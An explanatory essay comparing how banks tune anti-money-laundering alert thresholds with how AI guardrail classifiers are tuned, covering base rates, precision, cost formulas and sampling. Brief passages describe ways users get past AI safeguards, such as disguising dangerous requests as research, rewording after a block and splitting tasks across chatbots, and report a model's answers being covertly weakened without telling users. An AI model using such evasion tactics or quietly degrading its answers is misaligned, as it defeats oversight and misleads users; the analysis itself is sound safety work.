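# What anti-money-laundering alert systems teach about tuning AI guardrail thresholds

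## How do bank alert systems and AI guardrails decide what to flag?

Transaction monitoring software scans bank customers' transactions and raises an alert when a rule or score passes a set value. Banks use it because the law requires them to report signs of money laundering, which means moving criminal proceeds so that they look legitimate. A guardrail is a filter around a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It checks users' requests or the model's answers and can block, redirect or flag them. Both systems look for a few harmful events among many ordinary ones, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score or amount above which the system flags an event. Lowering the threshold catches more crime or misuse but also flags more innocent people.

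Most bank alerts do not stop the payment or notify the customer, whereas a guardrail block takes effect immediately and the user normally sees it. This difference affects almost everything else about the two systems.

### One deposit through a bank

US banks' duty to report dates from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires them to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. A fixed threshold is easy to enforce, but launderers can easily evade it by splitting a large sum into deposits just below it. According to Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, that weakness led the United States to introduce the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996. Banks must now file one on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect a link to crime, an attempt to evade the Act, or the lack of any apparent lawful purpose. Takáts explains that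 suspicion is left vague on purpose, so that launderers cannot learn a simple rule and stay under it, and banks have to keep studying how laundering works. The vagueness is international too. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of detection methods, leaves "suspicious" undefined to match the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards.

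Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,000 in cash on each of four days within a fortnight. The deposits go through as usual, and none triggers the automatic cash report because none reaches $10,000. But the bank's monitoring software also applies its own rules. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the FFIEC's manual for the government examiners who inspect banks' compliance programmes, gives typical examples. (The FFIEC is the council through which the US banking agencies coordinate their inspections.) One such rule flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another flags smaller sums that add up to, say, $30,000 over 15 days. The restaurant's deposits would trigger the first rule, and also the second if the bank totals all cash over the period.

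Many banks add what FFIEC calls "intelligent" systems, which compare an account with its own past or with similar customers. Such a system might flag a restaurant whose cash deposits doubled last month, but not one that has deposited the same large amount for ten years. Comparing an account only with its own past can mislead, though. A check-cashing business normally withdraws currency to pay its customers, so one that regularly deposits large amounts is unusual even if it has always done so. Banks can make these comparisons because they must also identify their customers and assess their risk, a duty known as know-your-customer.

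An analyst reviews the alert by checking the customer's file, the stated purpose of the account and perhaps the local news. The analyst closes the alert if there is a good explanation for the cash, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. Otherwise, the analyst opens a case and passes the findings to a person or committee with authority to file a report. FFIEC describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment", and the bank does not have to establish that a crime took place. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That period starts when the bank's review gives it reason to suspect the activity, not when the software raises the alert. Nobody at the bank may tell the restaurant owner about the report.

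The SAR goes to FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that writes the anti-money-laundering rules. FinCEN reported receiving 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, when 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies could search its database. Investigators often already have a name when they search it. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, 88.6% of the cases opened that year had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing tied to the main subject, but only 11.7% of investigations began with one. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), an audit for Congress, surveyed investigators and found that they used the reports most often to identify new subjects or to widen a case already under way. A report on the restaurant owner will probably sit in the database until a detective searches for it, which may never happen.

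### One request through a guardrail

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, to help redesign a snake-venom molecule that lowers blood pressure. The request has a medical precedent, since the hypertension drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. It also involves toxicology and molecular design, two areas where Anthropic restricts its stronger models.

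The first check is on the input. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers run on every request. These are smaller AI systems trained to recognise particular kinds of content. They check everything the model reads, including attached files, stored memory and search results, so text that the student never typed can trigger them. If the biology classifier flags a request, the software sends it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and the student sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Offensive cybersecurity requests may go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright.

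If no classifier flags the question, Opus 5.5 starts to answer. The model can still decline, because developers also train models to refuse some requests, and the student may not notice that the refusal came from the model rather than a classifier. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. After a block, the student can reword the question and try again, and a life-sciences organisation can apply for verified access with looser restrictions.

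*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic set the boundary for its Fable 5 classifier. The company wrote rules separating permitted from restricted content, produced training examples from the rules, and trained the classifier on them. It deliberately set the boundary to also block a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign, because skilled attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The bank's $7,000 cash rule is similar. It sits below the legal threshold because people with something to hide tend to keep their transactions just under that threshold.

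A slower process works at the level of the account. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes automated tools that flag conversations or accounts and trained staff who read the flagged material in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user (who may appeal) or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), but it did not publish the number of conversations or users they came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is many or few. This process, from flag to reviewer to possible report, is much closer to the bank's than the instant filter is.

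### Counting the mistakes

A few standard measures describe the errors of either system. The counts below are invented and cover 100,000 transactions or requests, of which 100 are truly harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful events that the system flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%.

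People often confuse the last two. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1% for a system whose flags are wrong 93% of the time. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the relation is

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Takáts uses a special case of this formula to calculate how likely laundering is when the bank's signal is high. In this case, the signal is equally reliable for criminal and legal transactions.

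Lowering the threshold moves events from the "not flagged" column to the "flagged" column in both rows. The system might then catch 90 of the harmful events and flag 2,997 of the harmless ones. Recall rises to 90%, the false positive rate triples to 3%, and precision falls below 3%. A better detector, by contrast, distinguishes harmful events from harmless ones more accurately, so it can flag fewer harmless events without missing more harmful ones.

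Real operators cannot fill in this whole table. The hardest cell to count is the 20 harmful events that nobody flagged. Money laundering has no direct victim to complain, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* points out, so it can stay hidden longer than card fraud. A person who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has no reason to complain either. Even the count of 80 correct flags depends on what counts as correct. A bank can easily count the alerts that led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), but a SAR records a suspicion, and the bank may never learn whether there was a crime.

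### Inspecting, blocking and reporting

The word "flag" covers three decisions, and a mistake costs something different in each.

| Decision | In a bank | At an AI company | Cost of a mistaken flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | An analyst reviews the alert | Software scans each request; staff read some flagged conversations | Staff time and some loss of privacy |
| Block | The bank may close the account, usually after a review | The guardrail refuses or reroutes the request at once; staff may later ban the user | A lost or weaker answer, or lost access |
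| Report | The bank must send a SAR to FinCEN | The company may refer the user to the police | Official suspicion of an innocent person, and police time |

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* divides the company's child-safety work the same way, into "detect, block, and report."

The three can differ in a single case. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account that had described scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed it. Some of them wanted to call the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), but the company's leaders applied a "higher threshold" for reporting and only banned the account. The user opened a second account and, in February 2026, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed how OpenAI handled the first account, because the software had already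 flagged it. The dispute was over the reporting threshold, which people applied.

Banks also separate the decision to flag activity from the decision to stop it. Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not oblige a bank to close the account, and FFIEC notes that the police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open. Banks stop payments mostly through separate systems for sanctions and card fraud.

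A bank's alert threshold determines what an analyst reviews, so a mistaken alert does the customer little harm as long as the analyst catches it. A guardrail's threshold usually determines the outcome without an analyst's review, so a mistake harms the innocent user immediately. That is a reason to want higher precision from a guardrail than from a bank's first alert. But nobody can take back a dangerous answer once the user has read it, whereas investigators can later trace a payment that went through. This favours a low threshold where the possible harm is extreme, and it was roughly Anthropic's reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

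A user who sees a block can complain, and Anthropic asks for reports of mistaken blocks so that it can narrow its filters. A bank customer can't complain about an alert that nobody mentioned. But an attacker who sees a block can also reword the request and try again, while a launderer gets no such feedback from a silent alert. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

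Like banks, AI companies could keep their flags secret, and Anthropic did so when it released Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the company deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about AI development without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic, and critics objected that a tool should either do the job or show that it won't. Opus 5.5 switches such requests to another model and labels the switch. Secrecy does little harm to an innocent bank customer because the payment still goes through, but a user who unknowingly gets a worse answer is harmed and has no way of finding out.

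### Earlier proposals to borrow from banking

Several writers and officials have already looked to bank law for ways to govern AI, including rules for verifying customers' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power verify their clients, report high-risk ones to the US government and refuse service to some. It would exempt smaller AI projects, because monitoring everything would yield too much information to be useful. *Banking rules are coming to AI* (Nover) reported that the Biden administration planned its own know-your-customer rules for the industry.

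*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) uses the Bank Secrecy Act and the law on child sexual abuse material as models for monitoring users for misuse of AI. Under the law on abuse material, online services must report what they find but need not look for it, so a company can avoid the duty by not looking. Banks can't avoid their duty this way. The comparison with banking is weakest on privacy. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974 partly because it covered specific categories of transactions, while conversations with a chatbot can expose a person's intimate thoughts. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests scanning only for signs of catastrophic misuse, such as work on biological weapons, and deleting the data after a set period.

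The Tumbler Ridge killings made it urgent to decide whether AI companies should have to report threats of violence. Van Dort (2026) explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that US law lets a company disclose messages in an emergency but does not require it to report such a threat. Van Dort proposes a mandatory tipline, with independent experts deciding which cases reach the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, asked for a legal reporting threshold that also "protects the companies", paNOW reported. US federal law has for years given banks similar protection from civil suits over the suspicious activity reports (SARs) they file. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

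Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, rejects the parallel between bank and AI reporting. Canadian banks send their reports to a central agency, which decides what to pass to the police, and an AI version of that agency could filter out some weak reports. Diab argues that it would still work from fragments of conversation, without knowing a user's psychiatric history or access to weapons. The objection has force because a bank knows who its customer is and has a record of the account, while a chatbot company often has little beyond the text. However, bank analysts also act on partial knowledge, and the law requires them to have only a reasonable suspicion, which a central agency and then the police can test.

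All of these proposals are about who must identify customers, keep records or report. None examines how banks choose the score that triggers an alert, what went wrong when they chose badly, or whether AI companies could learn from their experience. There seems to be no literature on that comparison, so the argument below is new, built from evidence that the two fields gathered separately.

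## Why do most alerts turn out to be false?

In 2017 a group of large US banks closed about 96 of every 100 alerts without reporting anything to the government. Badly set rules account for some of this, but the main cause is that money laundering is rare. It makes up so small a share of all transactions that even an accurate system will flag more innocent events than criminal ones. The same is true of AI guardrails, because few requests to a chatbot are dangerous.

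### What happened to 16 million alerts

The 96% comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or roughly one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-up from law enforcement, the median bank received it on 4% of its SARs.

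Banks dismiss most alerts at the first review, before they become cases. According to the law firm Sidley (2020), the institute also calculated that banks filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) on 42% of the alerts they turned into cases.

| Stage | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 16 million | 100% |
| Alerts that became cases | about 1.5 million | about 10% |
| SARs filed | 640,000 | 4% |
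| SARs that drew a follow-up from law enforcement | about 26,000 | about 0.16% |

The last row is the least reliable. The 640,000 SARs come from all 19 banks, but the 4% is a median across only the banks that record inquiries, so a bank with few reports counts as much as one with many. A bank also learns of police interest only when an investigator contacts it. GAO cites a FinCEN figure that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs by December 2019, but "reviewed" may mean only that someone opened or downloaded the file. The step from alerts to SARs is also approximate, because one SAR can cover several alerts and a SAR can start with a cashier's tip instead of an alert.

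The Bank Policy Institute, which sponsored the study, has an interest in the result. It lobbies for large banks, which pay for the reviews, and it offered the study as help in fixing an "outdated and misaligned" system. The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. Still, counts of alerts and SARs are routine business records, so they are hard to slant. The follow-up rate is less certain. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) estimates that nobody acts on 80 to 90% of the SARs that come from alerts. That would mean somebody acts on 10 to 20%, several times the institute's figure.

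Small banks can have even lower yields. One bank in GAO's audit, with between $500 million and $600 million in assets, reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs, about 0.1% of the alerts. GAO looked at only 11 banks and warns against generalising from them. On average, these banks spent about 83% of their suspicious activity reporting costs on monitoring and investigating alerts, and only about 7% on completing and filing the reports. The bank that filed nine SARs spent about $4,088 on each. A slightly smaller bank spent $309 per report, because most of its reports concerned customers who split up cash deposits, and each took staff less than two hours.

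### How many reports there are now

Filings have grown a lot since that survey. FinCEN received about 2.75 million SARs in 2019, according to its 2020 notice on the paperwork burden, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request*. Its *Year in Review for FY 2024* gives 4.7 million for the year to September 2024, or about 12,870 a day, and its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* gives 4.8 million for the following year. These totals include reports from casinos, money transmitters and brokers. Banks and credit unions filed 2.6 million of the 2024 reports, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Ten firms filed about 45% of the 2024 total, so a new threshold at one of them could change the national figure.

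The reviews count SARs but not the alerts that led to them. More SARs could therefore mean better alerts, more alerts or more willingness to file.

*Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower figure for 2025, just over 4.1 million for the calendar year, and credits FinCEN. The difference between calendar and fiscal years cannot explain a gap of 700,000. The two counts were close in 2022. FinCEN's *Supporting Statement* for a later paperwork review gives 4.37 million for that calendar year, compared with 4.3 million for the fiscal year. And since filings were rising, the calendar year, which ends three months later, should have the higher count.

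The lower figure probably comes from FinCEN's public query tool, *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)*. According to FinCEN's description, the tool leaves out blank or unknown fields, and its results may differ from other tallies. Alternatively, the lower count may omit continuing reports, which banks file when suspicious activity goes on after a first SAR. These made up about 15% of filings in 2019, and 15% of 4.8 million is 720,000, almost exactly the gap. But the match may be a coincidence, because FinCEN's description of the tool does not mention leaving out continuing reports, and Forvis Mazars' growth rate implies about 3.8 million SARs in calendar 2024, which is 19% below the fiscal-year total. The fiscal-year series is safer to quote because FinCEN publishes those totals itself and the 2022 figure agrees with the count from its filing system.

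### Where the 90 to 95% figure comes from

People who sell or write about monitoring software often say that 90 to 95% of its alerts are false. A typical blog post from the research firm Datos Insights, *Are You Too Negative About False Positives?*, puts "false positive rates" at 90% to 95% and gives no source. McKinsey puts the figure at more than 90% at most banks.

In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) collected the industry's estimates and found a wider range, from about 70% to 95%. The estimates came from PwC, EY, Bain and McKinsey, which all advise banks on compliance, and the oldest dated from 2010. Redhead, who once ran strategic intelligence on financial crime at HSBC, also conducted 63 interviews. Interviewees most often said that 80 to 90% of alerts were false and that 2 to 10% led to a report. Those figures seemed to have barely changed in decades. Two compliance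 professionals, however, had seen 20 to 30% of alerts lead to reports.

In 2010, the professional association ACAMS and the accounting firm EY asked more than 50 large institutions to estimate what share of their alerts were "productive" (*Global AML Insight Series*). More than half answered 10% or less, and a fifth answered less than 3%. But several reported over 50%, which pulled the average up to 24%. A writer could therefore report that "over 90% are false", based on the typical institution, or that "about three-quarters are false", based on the average.

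Sources also differ on what makes an alert productive or false. In that survey, an alert was productive if it was worth investigating, whatever the investigation found. Redhead counts alerts as false if investigators judge them neither unusual nor suspicious. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator quoted by Datos Insights, counts an alert as false if the activity turns out not to require a SAR. In the Bank Policy Institute's data, about 90% of alerts were false if that means the bank didn't open a case, and 96% if it means the bank didn't file a SAR. The popular figure is therefore about right for large US banks, but less reliable for any one part of a bank. According to EY figures that Redhead cites, 14% of alerts lead to reports in retail banking, 5% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets.

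The 90% figure is the share of alerts that turn out to be false, which means that precision is about 10%. Datos Insights and many others call this the false positive rate, but that term refers to the share of innocent transactions that are flagged. At a 90% false positive rate, the software would flag nine out of ten innocent transactions, and no bank could work that way.

The actual false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent transactions that get flagged, is tiny. Redhead puts the share of monitored transactions that end in a report below 0.005%. If 4% of alerts lead to reports, the software raises at most about one alert for every 800 transactions, and the false positive rate is around 0.12% or less. This is a rough estimate, because one alert can cover several transactions and some alerts that don't lead to a report may still be correct. But it shows that a system can leave more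 than 99.8% of innocent transactions alone and still be wrong about most of what it flags.

### The same arithmetic in a guardrail

Suppose a guardrail checks 100 million requests, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. These numbers are invented, and the true rate of harmful requests will depend on the company and the kind of harm. With a recall of 95%, the guardrail catches 950 of the harmful requests. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 99,999 of the 99,999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 950 out of 100,949 alerts, or 0.94%.

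The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 1,000 | 99,999 | 1.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 950 | about 10,000 | 8.7% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.001% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | 95,000 | 99,900 | 49% |

Perfect recall would barely improve precision, because it would catch only 50 more harmful requests. Precision improves when the guardrail flags fewer harmless requests or when harmful ones become more common. Half the flags are correct when the false positive rate is about equal to the base rate multiplied by recall. For a harm this rare, that means flagging fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless requests.

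A flag from this guardrail is still informative. It can help to rewrite the earlier formula for precision as odds:

odds that a flagged request is harmful = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*.

Here *r*/*f*, recall divided by the false positive rate, is 950, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 950. The odds start so low that this raises them only to about 1 to 105. A second check with the same recall and a false positive rate of 1% would then keep about 900 of the harmful requests and 1,000 of the harmless ones, raising precision to about 47%. Banks get a similar gain when analysts sort alerts into cases and cases into SARs. The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which may not hold for two classifiers with similar training data.

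For the same reason, a guardrail can look excellent in a test and poor in use. If half the requests in a test set are harmful, this same guardrail has a precision of 99.9%, solely because the mix of requests is different. To predict how its flags will perform, a company needs an estimate of how rare the harm is among its real users.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after something is flagged. At a bank, an analyst has to review every false alert, even if there are 100,000 of them. A guardrail that blocks automatically needs no reviewer, and someone who sends it 1,000 harmless requests will on average have one refused, which they may not mind much. The company has to decide whether stopping one harmful request is worth refusing about 105 harmless ones. It could be worth it to block help with a biological weapon, but not to block a rude joke.

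### Why banks struggle to write better rules

Precision depends heavily on false positives, so the obvious remedy is to write rules that flag fewer innocent customers. Some banks have made little effort to do this. Redhead cites Singapore's regulator, which found that many firms had no schedule for reviewing their settings, and a software specialist who kept meeting mid-sized firms that relied on "factory settings". In ACAMS and EY's survey, institutions that adjusted their systems more often tended to have more productive alerts. This is a correlation among about 50 self-reported answers, but it is what one would expect.

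Redhead doubts that neglect is the main problem. Banks know their customers reasonably well, but they do not know for certain what laundering looks like in transaction data, and they rarely find out whether their guesses were right. One investigator told Redhead that launderers "don't leave a calling card." A bank can therefore look for a broad pattern, which will fit many innocent customers, or a narrow one, which will miss criminals whose methods differ slightly. It also has only its own records, so a scheme that runs through four banks may look ordinary at each.

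Alerts from staff are much more likely to lead to reports. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of them do. An employee who refers a customer has usually met the person or noticed something odd, and has already discarded the cases with an easy explanation. This filtering raises the base rate of suspicious activity among the cases that reach formal review.

An AI company has an advantage over a bank because users often state what they want, while a $9,000 deposit looks the same whether it comes from a restaurant or a drug dealer. But the evidence can be just as scattered, because a person can split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions for several chatbots, much as a launderer uses several banks.

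### What counts as a correct flag

All these figures depend on someone deciding which alerts were correct. Banks normally count an alert as correct if it led to a SAR. But a SAR is not a finding that a crime took place, as the Bank Policy Institute notes in a press release, so an alert that leads to a SAR on an innocent restaurant owner still counts as correct. If an analyst wrongly clears a real launderer, the alert counts as false.

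The standard for filing can also change while customers and software stay the same. FinCEN (2026) clarified in its filing instructions that transactions at or near the $10,000 cash-reporting limit do not on their own require a SAR. The bank must at least have reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the report. If a bank that used to file on the pattern alone stops doing so, its measured precision falls, even though the same rule is flagging the same deposits. The effect could be large, since 18% of alerts concerned transactions split to stay under the limit at the banks in the 2017 survey that recorded alert types.

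Conversely, a bank that files on weak suspicions to be safe will turn more of its alerts into SARs, making its software appear more accurate. Protiviti (2023), a consultancy, advises banks not to tune their systems on the ratio of alerts to SARs alone. It would also consider how many known warning signs the rules cover and whether auditors and regulators have few criticisms. Checking the coverage of warning signs is sensible, but the lack of criticism measures how satisfied examiners are, which may have little to do with catching criminals.

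Guardrails have the same problem, except that developers count a flag as correct if the request breaks the company's own policy. Anthropic, for example, uses a deliberately wide "safety margin" for biology. If the pharmacology student's question about snake venom falls inside that margin, the flag counts as correct even though it is wrong about the student. A company could halve its reported errors by redrawing the policy's boundary, without changing how the filter treats any user.

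A small rate of labelling mistakes distorts measured precision more when the harm is rare. Suppose reviewers read all 100,949 flags from the invented guardrail, recognise every harmful request and wrongly mark just 1% of the harmless ones as violations. They will report about 1,950 violations, more than half of them mistakes, and the measured precision will be about twice the true precision.

AI companies can run a check that is harder for banks to run. Their staff can write requests that plainly break the policy, send them through the guardrail and count how many it catches. This measures recall on the attacks the staff thought of, but real attackers may think of others.

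## How do banks choose and test an alert threshold?

A bank begins by setting the threshold at an informed guess about where suspicious activity starts. It then reviews a sample of events above and below the threshold, and moves it if the guess looks wrong. Bankers call this tuning. An AI company could tune a guardrail with much the same arithmetic, although dangerous requests may be so rare that an ordinary sample would hardly ever contain one.

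### Setting and moving the line

Customers use their accounts differently, so a bank first groups similar customers. *Optimizing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring Systems Using SAS Analytical Tools* (Herhold, Overton and Hale, 2017) works through an example with 10 million transactions by 150,000 customers. The three consultants first discard entries that have no bearing on laundering, such as fees and balance inquiries. They separate businesses from personal customers, and an algorithm then sorts the personal customers into five groups by how they use their accounts. One group pays in a lot of cash, while another makes larger wire transfers. With a single threshold for everyone, the bank would keep flagging the second group's normal transfers and would rarely flag anyone else's, even very unusual ones.

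The consultants then take one group and plot how much each customer wired in a month, using only totals that had already triggered an alert. They leave out extreme values and expect the right threshold to lie above the lowest 60% of these totals and below the highest 10%. They divide that range into three bands and give investigators a random sample of alerts from each. Most alerts below about $155,250 prove unproductive, so the consultants set the threshold there.

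*JevRisk* (2026), a paper on rating bank customers' risk with a language model, also uses percentiles, because Canada's financial intelligence agency describes several warning signs without giving amounts. For example, *JevRisk* flags customers who received e-mail money transfers from at least nine people, roughly the top 5%. A percentile is a convenient starting value, but it measures only how unusual a customer is. A threshold at the top 5% would flag customers even in a group where everyone was honest, and if a tenth of a group were launderers, it would miss at least half of them.

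The bank therefore has to look at real cases on both sides of the threshold. In above-the-line testing, analysts check what the bank would lose by raising the threshold. In below-the-line testing, they review a sample of events just below it to see what suspicious activity the bank is missing. Suppose a rule flags monthly cash deposits over $50,000. If none of the last 200 alerts between $50,000 and $60,000 led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), the bank could consider raising the threshold to $60,000. If 20 out of 200 customers just below $50,000 warrant a SAR, it should consider lowering it. The share of all the rule's alerts that lead to SARs is a poor guide, because a few very large deposits can raise it even when no alert near the threshold leads to one.

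*Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* (2024), a white paper from the consultancy Deloitte, warns that a wish to keep costs low can influence how analysts judge the extra alerts. Herhold and colleagues suggest mixing below-the-line events into investigators' normal work without telling them which ones they are. Deloitte also advises against tuning each rule in isolation, because two rules may catch the same customers. Raising one threshold may then miss none of them, while raising both could miss many.

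All this reviewing takes time. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis supervised partly by staff of the Dutch bank Rabobank, compared five ways of searching for the right threshold on artificial data. The best was bisection, which tests the middle candidate, discards half the range and repeats, so 20 candidates take about five rounds. It needed the fewest reviews and ended close to the true threshold, though Vis wanted more tests on real transactions. Bisection works well if larger amounts are steadily more suspicious, but launderers break that pattern when they keep their deposits just under a known limit.

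Finally, the bank records what it changed and why, so that a later reviewer can see whether it raised a threshold because the alerts were useless or because it had too many. Under FFIEC's manual, managers should look for gaps before a rule goes live, test it periodically and be able to explain its threshold. The compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes, and someone independent should validate the system. The manual gives the example of a bank whose filter for split-up cash deposits flags only daily totals above $10,000, and so misses the customers it was meant to find.

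### When is a flag worth its cost?

Testing shows how often events near the line are harmful. To decide whether that is often enough to flag them, the bank has to compare the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an event is harmful, given everything the system knows about it. Let C_false be the cost of flagging a harmless event and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Ignoring the event costs *p* × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when

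*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

This simple version assumes that a flag prevents the harm and that reviewing a correct flag costs nothing. The dollar figures are invented. If a false alert costs $50 in analyst time, the threshold depends on the cost of a miss as follows.

| Cost of one miss | Flag if the probability of harm is above |
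|---|---|
| $950 | 5% |
| $4,950 | 1% |
| $1 million | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.000005%, or 1 in 20 million |

As the cost of a miss grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If 1 event in 100,000 is harmful, even an event of average risk is worth flagging once a miss costs more than about $5 million. At $1 billion per miss, the bank would have to flag nearly everything.

No bank could review all those alerts, so the formula needs another term. An analyst who opens one alert has less time for the others. Suppose a miss costs $1 million, the analysts can review 1,000 alerts a month, and the 1,000th most suspicious event has a 2% probability of being laundering. To review an event with a probability of 0.005%, they would have to drop that one, and reviewing it is worth about $20,000 on average. Writing V for the value of the review time that each flag uses up, the formula becomes

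*p* > (C_false + V) / (C_false + C_miss).

With V at about $20,000, the threshold rises from 0.005% to 2%.

The same calculation supports hiring more analysts. If one more review is worth about $20,000 and costs $50, the bank should keep hiring until the gap between value and cost is much smaller. A staff shortage is therefore only a temporary reason to keep the threshold where it is. FFIEC tells examiners that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels."

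Extra alerts can also make analysts worse at recognising real cases. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 40 real cases, and the analysts recognise 90% of them, or 36. The bank then lowers its threshold and gets another 1,000 alerts, which include 5 more real cases. If the analysts are now rushed and recognise only 75% of the 45, they find about 34, which is fewer than before the change.

A guardrail that blocks automatically uses no review time, so V is close to zero and only the burden on harmless users keeps the threshold up. Under the formula, where a miss could kill many people, the guardrail should then block nearly every request on the subject, as Anthropic roughly did with biology when it launched Fable 5. But C_false can rise as mistaken blocks accumulate, because a researcher who finds one block a nuisance may, after fifty, move to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

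The formula also overstates the case for flagging if C_miss includes harm that a flag would not prevent. For example, someone refused by one chatbot may find the same answer in a textbook. In banking, McKinsey estimated that nobody acts on 80 to 90% of the SARs that come from alerts. If flagging prevents only a tenth of the harm on average, a $1 million miss should count as $100,000, which makes the threshold ten times higher.

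C_miss is also the hardest number to estimate. Deloitte defines it as the fines and damaged reputation the bank would suffer, which may have little to do with the harm to anyone else. A regulator may never notice one missed drug dealer but may fine a bank heavily for misses that look systematic. Deloitte could not recommend a reliable way to estimate C_miss and suggests working backwards from the bank's current threshold. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold caught 10 more harmful events but added 1,998 false alerts. A bank that knows this and does not lower the threshold is treating one miss as no worse than about 200 false alerts.

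Working backwards can show that a bank tolerates 500 false alerts per catch on one rule and only 20 on another, for no good reason. Because the method assumes that the current thresholds are roughly correct, it can't show which rule has the right one.

### How much can a sample show?

There may be harmful events below the line even if analysts find none in their sample. If the true share of harmful events below the line is *q*, the probability that *n* randomly chosen events include none of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* were 1%, a sample of 300 would include no harmful events only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A bank that reviews 300 events and finds none harmful can therefore say with 95% confidence that *q* is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

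An upper limit of about 1% may be good enough for a bank. If 10,000 events a month fall just below the threshold, up to about 100 of them could be suspicious, and managers can decide whether to accept that. Vis used samples of 264 events in the main experiments, which would give an upper limit of about 1.1%.

For a guardrail, a limit of 1% is too high, because it would allow a million harmful requests in every 100 million. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team would have to review about 300,000 random requests without finding a harmful one. At a minute each, the review would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

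Harmful requests that a guardrail misses are even rarer. Out of 100 million requests, the invented guardrail described earlier misses 50 harmful ones, or about 1 in every 2 million requests it lets through. A random sample would need about 6 million of the requests it lets through to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful request.

The team can use the guardrail's own scores to decide where to sample. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed requests are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold. That is 1 in 500, so a sample of 1,500 from this band would very probably include at least one. The other 10 scored low, perhaps because the senders disguised them well, and a sample of practical size is unlikely to find them.

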